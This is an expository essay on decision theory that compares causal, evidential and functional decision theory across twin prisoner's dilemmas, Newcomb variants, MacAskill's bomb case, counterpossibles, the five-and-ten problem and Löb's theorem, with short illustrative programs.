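The sums are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the forecast. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, holds that only some prisoner's dilemmas match Newcomb's problem in this way. Lewis noted that if the prisoners are too unlike each other, or the guaranteed sum is too large, every decision theory recommends defecting.

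Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, since each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. The argument is strongest when the players are exact copies. But *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* warns that sympathy may affect people's judgement of this case, because it is hard to imagine harming someone who is literally oneself and not caring.

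*Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021) describes a deterministic AI system that cares only about its own money. The authorities copy it, move the copy far away, and give both systems identical inputs, including a room with a whiteboard and markers. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. They are too far apart for even light to travel between them before both have chosen. Yet whatever the original writes on its whiteboard, the copy writes too. If someone offered the original ten million dollars to make the whiteboards differ, it would fail however hard it tried.

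CDT recommends defecting, because the agent has no causal influence on its copy and gets $1,000 more by defecting whatever the copy does. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the copy will defect. Under CDT, cooperating is then worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and defecting is worth $11,000. Carlsmith objects that the agent shouldn't expect $10,000 from cooperating, because it is certain to get $1,000,000 if it cooperates.

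EDT recommends cooperating because doing so would be strong evidence that the twin will cooperate too. FDT also recommends cooperating, but for a different reason, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) explains in terms of control. The agent controls what its algorithm returns, and the twin runs the same algorithm, so the agent also controls what the twin's algorithm returns.

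Lewis would defect even if he were certain the other prisoner would decide as he did, for the same reason he would take both boxes. On this view, two defecting twins can regret being in the situation without regretting their choices, because if either had cooperated, the other would still have defected and the cooperator would have got nothing. Neal also recommends defecting, given the usual assumptions about what the players want, though he notes that those assumptions rule out most people's actual motives.

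Changing those motives is another way to get cooperation. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses a version in which twins each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose each twin minds the other's sentence as much as her own. If the other stays silent, their sentences total two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is therefore never worse, and CDT can recommend it.

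Choosing for every run at once is a sensible way to design agents that cooperate, but it doesn't give Carlsmith's agent a reason to cooperate, because that agent doesn't care about its copy. Not knowing which of the two it is doesn't give it a reason either, since either one gets $1,000 more by defecting. The self-locating argument for one-boxing worked because the agent in the Predictor's run wanted the original to have the money.

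Carlsmith thinks the case reveals a real kind of control over things the agent can't cause, including things in the past. Suppose the authorities made the copy on Monday and the agent chooses on Friday. Someone could store another copy of the Monday state, run it after Friday with the same inputs, and watch it do what the agent did. The agent can't change what its Monday state leads to, but its choice on Friday settles what that state led to all along. Leslie (1991) calls a similar relation "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as causing for getting things done. Claiming such control goes further than Lewis's defence of free will, which holds that a judge can have the ability to raise her hand without having any power over the past.

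If the agent controls its copy, the copy must control the agent in the same sense, which makes "control" sound like the wrong word. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov suggests avoiding this problem by thinking of the agent as the algorithm that all its instances carry out, rather than as one instance that controls the others.

### How functional decision theory makes the choice

FDT turns this idea into a procedure. It grew out of an earlier theory that Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, based on representing the decision-maker as a computation that may be correlated with others. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a decision problem with a graph, in which arrows lead from each fact to the facts that depend on it. FDT adds a node for the output of the agent's decision function on its present input. In Newcomb's problem, two chains of arrows start there:

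```
output -> Predictor's run -> opaque box -> money
output -> original's act  -> money
```

The agent then goes through these steps:

1. It supposes that the output is "one box".
2. It follows the arrows from that node and recalculates everything they lead to. Both runs take one box, so the opaque box is full.
3. It leaves everything else as it was.
4. It calculates the expected payoff.
5. It repeats this for "both boxes" and returns whichever output has the higher payoff.

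CDT uses a similar procedure but starts from the original's act. No arrow leads from there to the opaque box, so its contents stay the same. A short program shows the difference when the re-run is exact:

```
def payoff(act, forecast):
    money = 0
    if forecast == "one box":
        money = money + 1000000
    if act == "both boxes":
        money = money + 1000
    return money
```

A CDT agent compares `payoff("one box", f)` with `payoff("both boxes", f)` for the same forecast `f`, and the second is always $1,000 higher. An FDT agent compares `payoff("one box", "one box")`, which is $1,000,000, with `payoff("both boxes", "both boxes")`, which is $1,000. If the Predictor is only 99% accurate, the expected values are the same under FDT and EDT.

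Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent that follows FDT won't switch to taking both boxes at the last moment to get the extra thousand, even though it is nearly certain that it will one-box and so that the box is full. The agent can consider taking both boxes only by supposing that its function returns "both boxes", and in that case the box is probably empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the dominance argument in a similar way. They argue that supposing the act changes while the forecast stays the same is like supposing that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. Every theory has its own version of dominance, which depends on what it holds fixed. Dominance therefore supports two-boxing only if the forecast is held fixed, and a two-boxer can still insist that it should be. FDT also needs a way to work out what would follow if a function returned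 a different output from its actual one, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general account of this.

FDT and EDT can recommend different actions, because FDT ignores correlations that don't come from the agent's function. Suppose a woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in just two cases: the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Under EDT, she should pay when the letter comes, because paying is a sign that she has no termites. Under FDT, she should refuse, because what her function returns affects only whether she gets a letter. If 1% of houses have termites, someone who always pays loses an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, while someone who always refuses loses an average of $10,000. CDT also recommends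 refusing, since paying doesn't remove termites.

### One output or two positions

An agent that does not know which run it is can affect either the forecast or the payout, but not both, so CDT averages the $1,000,000 gain and the $1,000 loss from one-boxing to get a gain of $499,500. FDT chooses the output of both runs together, so one-boxing fills the box and also gives up the $1,000, for a gain of $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000.

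The gain under FDT stays the same however many exact re-runs the Predictor adds. FDT doesn't require the Predictor's run to be conscious. It can also apply when the Predictor looks up the ten-line program's choice in a table, because the table's contents depend on what the program returns.

The two approaches also differ for a selfish agent, meaning one that wouldn't care about the original if it were the Predictor's run. CDT recommends that this agent two-box. Under FDT, the agent's output still determines what is in the box if the agent is the original, so with an even chance of being either run, one-boxing gains an expected ½ × $999,000 = $499,500. The replication argument therefore gives a selfish agent a reason to one-box that the self-locating argument doesn't, provided the agent accepts the replication argument's fifth step.

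### A thousand agents and one volunteer

The replication argument doesn't always favour helping others. In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) imagines 1,000 agents who decide by the same deterministic procedure and observe the same things. Each can pay $1 to volunteer or do nothing. If at least one volunteers, each agent who didn't gets $1 million. Volunteers get nothing, and each agent cares only about its own winnings.

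It would be best if exactly one agent volunteered, but identical agents can't arrange that. Either all volunteer and lose a dollar each, or none does and nobody gains or loses anything. FDT therefore recommends not volunteering, as CDT and EDT do.

Concern for others can even make things worse here under CDT. Suppose each agent cares equally about everyone's money and expects the other 999 to do nothing. Volunteering would then get the others $999 million and cost the agent $1, so under CDT it should volunteer. But every agent reasons this way, so they all volunteer and nobody gets a million. The replication argument avoids this mistake because one agent can't volunteer alone.

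Now suppose each agent learns a different serial number from 1 to 1,000. The numbers don't affect the payoffs, but the agents no longer have the same input, so they can choose differently. CDT and EDT still recommend doing nothing. FDT's recommendation depends on which version the agents follow. If each agent considers only the output for its own number, loops thinks it will treat the other agents' choices as independent and do nothing. But Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy, a rule that gives an output for every input.

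One such policy is that only number 1 volunteers. An agent that didn't know its number could expect to get

(999 × $1,000,000 − $1)/1,000 ≈ $999,000.

There are 1,000 equally good policies of this kind, one for each possible volunteer. The agents must all choose the same one, which they do if they break the tie with the same rule, such as picking the lowest number. If they used different rules, several might volunteer, or none. A reader of the post doubts that a good decision theory should pick one option arbitrarily instead of tossing a coin.

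Agent number 1 already knows its number, and it pays a dollar for nothing. The loss is small, but the same reasoning applies at much higher prices. If volunteering cost $900 million, the policy would still be worth (999 × $1,000,000 − $900,000,000)/1,000 = $99,000 on average, so under FDT number 1 should still volunteer. As loops points out, an agent that learns its number first might not want to commit itself to FDT. The original replication argument requires less of an agent, because it applies only to runs that have the same input, and none of them knows that it will be the one to pay.

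### When both boxes are transparent

In another variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The Predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing both boxes full. If the agent sees the million, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000.

Under FDT, the agent considers what its function returns when it sees a full box. With a Predictor who is right 99% of the time, and an agent that takes both boxes when the second is empty, the expected payoffs are

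output "one box": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

output "both boxes": 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

FDT therefore recommends leaving the $1,000 behind, even though the agent can see that the million is there.

CDT can also recommend one-boxing if the agent might be the Predictor's run. To find out what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the Predictor has to show its run a full box too, so the agent can't conclude from seeing the million that it is the original. Suppose the re-run is exact and the agent expects to take one box whenever the second is full. Then it is equally likely to be either run. If it is the Predictor's run, one-boxing gains the original $999,000, because otherwise the original would find an empty box and get only $1,000. If it is the original, one-boxing costs $1,000. The average gain is ½ × $999,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,000. This argument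 works only if the agent can't tell which run it is, whereas FDT recommends one-boxing even to an agent that knows it is the original.

Schwarz finds FDT's advice in such cases "insane". His example involves a blackmailer who is very good at predicting who will pay. Suppose a man is being blackmailed, can avoid ruin by paying $1, and will never be blackmailed again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who would refuse. Schwarz replies that the man is already being blackmailed, so he can't choose to avoid it. Similarly, an agent that sees the million can't choose whether it is there.

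Yudkowsky and Soares respond that agents who follow FDT end up richer, because they usually find the box full. They also compare the problem with one from Derek Parfit. A driver who is very good at detecting lies finds someone dying in the desert, and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. According to CDT and EDT, she shouldn't pay once there, so if the driver can tell that she follows either theory, she never reaches the city. Many people think she should pay but would take both transparent boxes, although the two problems have the same structure. The comparison is good, but it could equally persuade someone that she needn't pay the driver, especially if gratitude and the value of keeping promises explain why paying seems right.

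Whether FDT makes agents richer depends on which agents you compare. Among agents who see a full box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more than those who take one, and the same is true among agents who see an empty box. FDT does better only if you also count how often each kind of agent sees a full box. Schwarz agrees that this matters to an engineer designing an agent, but denies that it settles what the agent should do once it can see the money. He adds that an engineer shouldn't build an agent that follows FDT if somebody punishes agents for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, because the punishment depends on the agent's theory and not just on what it does.

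Schwarz also describes a case in which nobody punishes anyone for following FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under FDT, he should therefore have children, even though he exists whatever he does now. A defender of FDT could count the people who would otherwise never have been born, but it seems odd for a man who is already alive to make himself miserable because of them.

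### The bomb in the left-hand box

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) presents the most troubling problem for FDT. The last person in the universe has to take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A Predictor who died long ago simulated her and put the bomb there if and only if the simulation took the right-hand box. The Predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the forecast was "Right".

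Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. According to MacAskill, under FDT she should take the left-hand box, which contains the bomb. If her algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too, so there would almost certainly have been no bomb and she would have saved $100. A policy of taking the left-hand box leads to death once in 10²⁴ cases, so under FDT that policy is better unless she values avoiding death at more than $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶.

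MacAskill argues that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, on which an agent who is certain what each option will lead to should take the one with the best result. Carlsmith doesn't think violating it is a decisive objection to a theory. Both sides can agree that it is often good to be the kind of agent that keeps such commitments, and he suspects the remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call keeping them "rational". But the woman still has to take one of the boxes, and taking the one with the bomb will kill her whether or not we call that choice rational.

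The story leaves out what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb and no note, its input differed from hers. Her function could then return "Left" for an agent that sees no bomb and "Right" for one that does. The version of FDT that chooses whole policies would recommend this, and she would live. MacAskill's objection requires the simulation to have seen a bomb too.

If the predictor simulated her, and she can't tell whether she is the simulation, she isn't certain what her choice will lead to, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply. But CDT doesn't clearly recommend the left-hand box. Suppose she cares about what happens to the original. If she expects to take the right-hand box, she is about equally likely to be the simulation or the original. Choosing "Left" would save the original $100 if she is the simulation, but kill her if she is the original, so she should take the right-hand box and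 pay the $100. If she expects to take the left-hand box, she is almost certainly the simulation, because an original who would take that box almost never sees a bomb. Choosing "Right" would then put a bomb in the box that the original is going to take, so she should choose "Left". Both policies are therefore compatible with CDT and thirding.

When the boxes are opaque, one can recommend one-boxing without relying on FDT. No run knows what is in the box, so the replication argument never requires an agent to accept an outcome it can see is worse. Someone can therefore choose for every run at once when all the runs know the same things, and still refuse to take the box with the bomb.

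### How alike two runs have to be

Suppose one of two twins in a prisoner's dilemma sits in a red room and the other in a blue one. Their inputs now differ, so the second step of the replication argument no longer guarantees that they will do the same thing. But an agent that chooses a whole policy can compare all four possibilities:

| Policy | Twin in the red room gets | Twin in the blue room gets | Average |
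|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cooperate only in the red room | $0 | $1,001,000 | $500,500 |
| Cooperate only in the blue room | $1,001,000 | $0 | $500,500 |
| Always defect | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The policy with the best average payoff ignores the room's colour. The twin in the blue room would do slightly better if both twins followed a policy of cooperating only in the red room, but the twin in the red room would prefer the opposite policy. If the agents' program never uses the colour, its output must be the same in both rooms, so the original argument works without considering policies.

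It isn't always obvious whether an input is irrelevant. Suppose the ten-line program receives a remark about the colour of the walls as an input of 0, which favours neither choice. If both runs receive a 0 at the same point, one for red and the other for blue, they do the same calculation. But if only one run receives the remark, its pseudo-random generator takes an extra step and tosses its coin an extra time. With the usual inputs of 2, −1 and 1, the extra toss changes the choice for four of the sixteen seeds (0, 2, 3 and 14). Whether a difference between the runs is relevant therefore depends on whether it can affect the output, not on whether it is a reason for choosing either way.

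Two agents can also differ in many ways and still reach the same decision for the same reasons. *notes on can you control the past* argues that cooperation requires only a shared way of deciding, which is a small part of a mind. For example, two people may reason identically about a prisoner's dilemma but draw quite different things on a whiteboard.

Carlsmith agrees that a strong correlation still counts if the copying is slightly inaccurate or the twins wear hats of different colours. But he finds the case for cooperating most convincing when the choices match no matter what the agent tries. Leslie imagines someone who has faced Newcomb's problem twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as possible at the last moment, and the forecaster has predicted every choice correctly. After that many trials, it is hard to believe that the forecaster will be wrong next time. Imperfect copies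 who chose this erratically would soon make different choices, although they might still choose alike when real money was at stake and both thought carefully.

MacAskill points out that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a Predictor can do better than chance by asking where people come from. FDT seems to treat the link between nationality and choice as mere correlation, and so to recommend two-boxing. He thinks this undermines the theory, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the Predictor worked. The objection is serious for anyone who adopted FDT in order to one-box in every version of the problem, but it doesn't affect the replication argument, which is only about runs of the same function.

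MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a forecaster that models the agent and a physical process that merely correlates with its choice. If one gradually turned into the other, FDT's advice would suddenly change at some point. An agent that is unsure which kind it faces can weigh the two possibilities. Suppose it gives a probability of *s* to the forecast depending on its function and always matching its output, and 1 − *s* to the forecast being independent. Under FDT, the gain from one-boxing is

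*s* × $999,000 − (1 − *s*) × $1,000 = *s* × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

The gain increases smoothly with *s* and is positive if *s* is above one in a thousand. This deals with ignorance about how the forecaster works. But MacAskill objects that there may be no fact for the agent to be ignorant of. Soares and Levinstein admit that FDT still needs an account of when two algorithms are similar.

Even exact duplication may be partly a matter of interpretation. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same function if it means the opposite in that country. He concludes that no physical fact settles whether two machines run the same algorithm, and adds that under some interpretation part of the American economy might be running FDT.

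The calculators are the easier case. Whichever way one reads the sign, anyone who knows how the machines are built can work out what one shows from what the other shows. A Predictor whose run returned "both boxes" whenever the agent would take one could still fill the box correctly by reading the results in reverse. But an interpretation of the economy can't predict anything if somebody has to know what the agent chose before writing it down. One could therefore require a translation that somebody can state before either run begins and that works for every input the agent might receive. An encrypted copy of the ten-line program would pass this test, but the economy almost certainly wouldn't.

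## Reasoning about a computation that could not have come out differently

Under FDT, an agent supposes that its decision function returns each possible output in turn. If the agent is a fixed program with a fixed input, only one of these suppositions is mathematically possible. With a seed of 4 and the usual inputs, the ten-line program returns "both boxes". The statement that it returns "one box" is mathematically false, like 6288 + 1048 = 3159.

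A counterfactual about a computation's result is harder to deal with than one about physical events. A small miracle could make the last simulated toss come up +1 in a particular computer, but no miracle could change what the program's rules imply for a seed of 4. A counterfactual whose "if" part is logically or mathematically impossible is called a counterpossible, and an agent that compares its possible outputs seems to need one for every output it rejects.

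### What follows from a false sum

In standard logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. One can also derive any B directly from a mathematically false A. Suppose 6288 + 1048 = 3159. The sum is also 7336, so 7336 = 3159. Subtracting 3159 from both sides gives 4177 = 0, and dividing by 4177 gives 1 = 0. Multiplying by a million gives 1,000,000 = 0, which implies that a box containing zero dollars contains a million dollars.

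Lewis and Stalnaker evaluate a counterfactual by looking at the possible worlds most like ours in which its "if" part is true, so an ordinary counterfactual isn't trivially true just because its "if" part is false. A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose "if" part is impossible, such as "if the sum were 3159". No possible world makes that part true, so on their accounts every counterpossible is trivially true.

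Schwarz points out that counting every conditional with an impossible antecedent as true would ruin FDT. It would be true that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the second box would be empty, but also that the box would contain a million, or a round square. Mathematicians do suppose impossible things, such as a largest prime number, but only to derive a contradiction and reject the supposition. An agent instead needs to work out what would happen if the supposition were true, so that it knows what it would get from the act it rejects.

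### The five-dollar bill and the ten-dollar bill

The five-and-ten problem shows how badly an agent can go wrong by using the logician's "if". *Embedded Agency* (2019), which credits the problem to Fallenstein and Garrabrant, describes an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Here is a simple version in which the agent knows both programs and searches for proofs about them:

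```
def world():
    if agent() == 10:
        return 10
    else:
        return 5

def agent():
    for proof in proofs_up_to(limit):
        if proof establishes, for some x > y,
           "if agent() == 5 then world() == x, and
            if agent() == 10 then world() == y":
            return 5
    return 10
```

The agent takes $10 unless it finds a proof that taking $5 pays more. That looks safe, but if the limit is high enough, it takes the $5. The proof that misleads it establishes this statement:

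> **S:** If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10, it gets nothing.

The first stage of the argument is as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S within the limit.
2. Then the agent finds it, or an earlier proof of the same kind, and takes $5.
3. So it gets $5, and the first half of S is true.
4. The agent doesn't take $10, so the second half of S is trivially true.
5. So if S is provable, S is true.

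These steps don't prove S, but Löb's theorem shows that a proof exists. If a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. The system can prove that conditional by carrying out the five steps above, so it proves S, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The usual form of the theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Critch's bounded form, which guarantees a proof within the limit once the limit is large enough.

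The theorem's proof uses Gödel's method for constructing sentences about their own provability. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose L is provable. Then the system can prove both L and that L is provable, which together let it prove S. We are assuming that S is true if it is provable, so S is true. This establishes "if L is provable, then S", which is equivalent to L. The system has therefore proved L, so L is provable, and S follows.

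*Embedded Agency* notes that the agent can't correct its error by thinking longer. S is true, so more thought won't refute it. The agent's mistake is to treat the second half of S as information about what would happen if it took the $10.

A similar agent can miss out on the $1 million in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the Predictor reruns the agent exactly, and the agent takes one box unless it can prove that two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. If such a proof exists, both runs find it and take both boxes, so the second box is empty and two-boxing pays $1,000. The claim that one-boxing pays nothing is trivially true because neither run one-boxes. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, so the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1 million.

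Löb's theorem also causes trouble for agents that reason about their own beliefs. In many standard logics of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, so "if the agent knows S, then S" holds for every S. If such a logic also includes sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's argument proves every S, including the false ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics that avoid this. They keep an agent's beliefs consistent, but the agent still has to work out what it would get by taking the $10.

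### Acting against a proof

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes one repair, which decision theorists call the chicken rule. The agent defies any proof of what it will do. Before it compares payoffs, it looks for a proof that it won't take a particular bill, and if it finds one, it takes that bill.

This blocks the misleading proof. The agent can prove from the first program that taking $10 pays $10. If it could also prove that taking $10 pays nothing, it could combine the two proofs into a proof that it doesn't take $10. But it would take the $10 on finding that proof, so the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, the misleading proof doesn't exist.

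The combined proof is slightly longer than the misleading one, so the agent has to search further for proofs about its act than for proofs about its payoffs. If neither search has a limit, the agent also needs a way to determine that no proof exists, which a finite search can't always do. Some versions therefore give the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop.

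The agent also can't prove in its own system that it will never have to use the rule. An inconsistent system proves everything, so such a proof would show that the system is consistent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that, by Löb's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. If the agent's axioms did contain a contradiction, or if a hardware fault produced a false proof, the rule could make the agent do something terrible because it had "proved" that it wouldn't.

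### Being unsure of one's own output

Another repair replaces proofs with probabilities that express logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts one hasn't worked out. Halfway through its inputs, the ten-line program hasn't computed its output, so a more sophisticated version could give both outputs a positive probability. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with how mathematicians reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

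The agent can then ask how likely the second box is to be full given that its function returns "one box", and given that it returns "both boxes". This works when the prediction comes from an exact rerun, as long as the agent is unsure what its function will return. If it becomes certain that it will take both boxes, the usual formula for the probability given "one box" divides zero by zero. Schwarz replies that many philosophers, including Hájek, think such probabilities can still have values. Even if they can, an agent needs a reason to choose one value over another when the event is impossible.

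Leaving an agent slightly unsure of its own action doesn't always help. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse its choice, in which case it will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If the agent follows EDT and believes that it almost always takes $1, it treats taking $100 as a sign that a cosmic ray has hit it, and so values that action at $100 − $1,000 = −$900. It therefore takes the $1, and its belief about itself remains accurate.

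This is the five-and-ten problem again, with probabilities instead of proofs. An agent can avoid it by ignoring correlations that happen to hold between its act and other events, as CDT and FDT do, but then it needs a way to decide which correlations to keep.

### Taking the agent out of the model

People don't usually include themselves in the calculations they use to plan. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) tells a parable about robots in the asteroid belt that deliver pizzas by launching them. A customer sues a robot for taking an hour over a delivery that could have taken 15 minutes. The robot argues that a perfectly detailed simulation of its station, including the robot itself, could never contain the faster launch, because the robot's programming ruled it out. The judge prefers the ordinary planning simulation, which covers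 only the pizza's path and accepts any launch speed.

The planning simulation treats the robot's choice as an input, so it can simulate without contradiction a launch that the robot didn't make. The same approach works for the two bills. If we replace `agent()` with 10 in the first program, the program returns 10, and we don't have to suppose that the agent's program gives a different result.

Newcomb's problem with an exact rerun contains the agent twice:

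```
def world():
    forecast = agent()
    act = agent()
    return payoff(act, forecast)
```

The programmer gets FDT's comparison by replacing both calls with the same choice, and CDT's by replacing only the second, because the forecast then stays as it was. So the programmer has to choose between something like FDT and something like CDT before the calculation starts.

Replacing every copy is also difficult. The Predictor might use an encrypted copy of the agent, a rewritten version or a table of its outputs, in which case `agent()` appears only once. Searching for every part of the world that computes the same function won't always work, because no general method can always tell whether two programs compute the same function.

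### An agent that can run its Predictor

Suppose the agent has a copy of the Predictor's program and a faster computer. It can then try to find out what is in the box by working out the forecast. If the Predictor forecasts by running the agent, neither program ever finishes:

```
def predictor():
    return agent()

def agent():
    forecast = predictor()
    return best_reply(forecast)
```

Robots in the parable that try the detailed simulation see a simulated robot start its own simulation, and so on until the computer runs out of memory. The same thing happens when an agent runs a complete copy of itself, since each run starts another.

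The Predictor can avoid this by reasoning about the agent's program without running it. It can infer that the agent will know the forecast before choosing, and that taking both boxes will pay $1,000 more whatever the forecast is. If `best_reply` simply picks the higher payoff, the agent must take both boxes, so the Predictor leaves the second box empty. The agent, with its faster computer, completes the same reasoning, correctly concludes that the second box is empty, and takes both boxes for $1,000.

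The agent would have done better if it couldn't use what it learned. There are four ways to respond to a known forecast:

| What the agent does | Forecasts that would be correct | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box whatever the forecast | "one box" | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes whatever the forecast | "both boxes" | $1,000 |
| Does what the forecast says | either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
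| Does the opposite | neither | depends on the Predictor's mistake |

Under EDT, the agent should pay not to know the forecast, just as it should pay to avoid Pollock's genetic test. If the Predictor is right 99% of the time, it should pay up to $979,000. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same objection with transparent boxes, where an agent that follows EDT would pay for a blindfold. An agent that follows CDT takes both boxes whether or not it knows the forecast, so it loses nothing by looking.

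Under FDT, the agent takes one box even after it has calculated that the Predictor's program returns "one box", as it does when it can see the million. But to consider two-boxing, it now has to suppose two mathematical falsehoods, that its own algorithm outputs "two boxes" and that the Predictor's program returns something other than what the agent has already calculated.

### Kocurek's two readings

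Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the "main drawback" of FDT compared with CDT, but they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. People often manage to think about how their choices affect other people's predictions of them, and an agent needs only this narrow kind of counterpossible reasoning.

In another variant, the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. It goes through a list of functions, imagines using each one, and does what the best of them would do. But the Predictor forecasts the output of the function the agent really uses, which is the one that searches the list, so if the agent imagines changing only its own function, the forecast stays the same. It would have to imagine the Predictor forecasting as if the real function had a different output, which is what the variant was supposed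 to avoid.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that most agents can avoid counterpossibles. "The agent's algorithm" can mean the particular function that the agent uses, or whichever function the agent happens to use. The ten-line program cannot return "one box" with a seed of 4, but whatever program is in this computer could return "one box", because the computer could have held a different program. Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, says the second reading is enough to give FDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem.

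If the different program had already been in the computer when the Predictor copied it, the Predictor would have run that program and filled the box. If somebody had installed it after the copying, the forecast would have been the same. So this reading needs a rule about when the difference begins, as do theories on which the past would have been different.

The second reading also works less well when nobody has copied anything. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that humans and aliens might independently develop the same decision theory. If a human had used a different one, there is no obvious reason the aliens would have too. But under FDT, the human's choice is supposed to count as a choice for the aliens too.

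The first reading matters to an agent that is certain which function it uses and would stay certain whatever that function returned. Kocurek thinks few people have this certainty, except perhaps after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or if they are utterly convinced of one decision theory. But an artificial agent that can read its own source code may well have it, and FDT's designers had such agents in mind. An agent that knows it is the ten-line program with a seed of 4 can't suppose that it is a different program without giving up something it knows.

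### Supposing the impossible

To handle such agents, Kocurek reviews several accounts of counterpossibles, which are conditionals with impossible antecedents. Some use impossible worlds, as Nolan does. Others add mathematical facts to causal models, so that one can change a mathematical fact and see what depends on it. Kocurek's own approach reinterprets the words. To work out what would follow if a false sum were true, one looks for an interpretation of its symbols that makes it true, then checks what else is true on that interpretation.

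One of Schwarz's worries concerns an agent who supposes something mathematically false but remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. The agent gives a probability of 1 both to the axioms and to a claim they rule out. This breaks the rules of probability, and the agent needs probabilities to calculate expected values. Kocurek replies that the theorist who states those rules and the agent who makes the supposition can use words such as "not" differently. If the agent supposes that a statement and its negation are both true, the theorist can describe this as a change in what the agent means by "not". The theorist's own "not" keeps its usual meaning, and the agent's probabilities still follow the rules.

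Another of Schwarz's worries remains, which is that FDT's outputs in other problems might change if its output in one problem were different. An agent might then choose an act because of what a different act would achieve in a different problem.

The ten-line program shows why this is hard to settle. Its last test returns "one box" if the leaning is greater than zero. If we read "greater than" as "less than", the program returns "one box" with a seed of 4, but its choice also changes for the other fifteen seeds. If we instead read the 8 in the rule for the coin as a 7, the program also returns "one box" with a seed of 4, but its choice changes for only one other seed, seed 13. Both interpretations make the supposition true, but they lead to different choices for all but one of the other seeds. Kocurek admits that context has to determine which interpretations are reasonable, so the problem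 isn't completely solved.

### A logical "do" operation

In a causal model, the "do" operation sets a variable to a chosen value, cuts the arrows that lead into it and recalculates whatever depends on it. FDT needs a similar operation for the output of a function. A 2026 attempt to define one starts from the fact that, in a logical graph, the agent may already have observed something that depends on the function's output. Under CDT this can't happen, because whatever depends on the agent's act lies in the future.

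For example, the traveller whom a driver rescued from the desert already knows she is in the city when she decides whether to pay. Under FDT, whether she is there depends on what her decision function returns. If she treats her arrival as fixed, paying only costs her $1,000. The operation therefore has to discard everything that depends on the function's output before it recalculates. An agent that has simulated its Predictor would also have to discard the forecast.

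The next step is to find the arrows, which show what depends on what. On this proposal, two mathematical facts are related if a proof of one would help prove the other. The Predictor's forecast and the original's act are related in this way. But once we know what the program returns, the forecast doesn't help any further in working out the act. This suggests that both depend on the program's output and neither depends on the other.

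An agent that already knows all three facts can't detect any of this, because learning one of them no longer changes its beliefs about the others. It could go back to an earlier state of its own beliefs, or use an early stage of a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. A third suggestion is to measure how much the arguments for two facts have in common, which the agent can do even if it knows both.

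Even then, the relations between facts don't always determine the arrows. These two graphs fit the same evidence:

```
forecast <- output -> act
forecast -> output -> act
```

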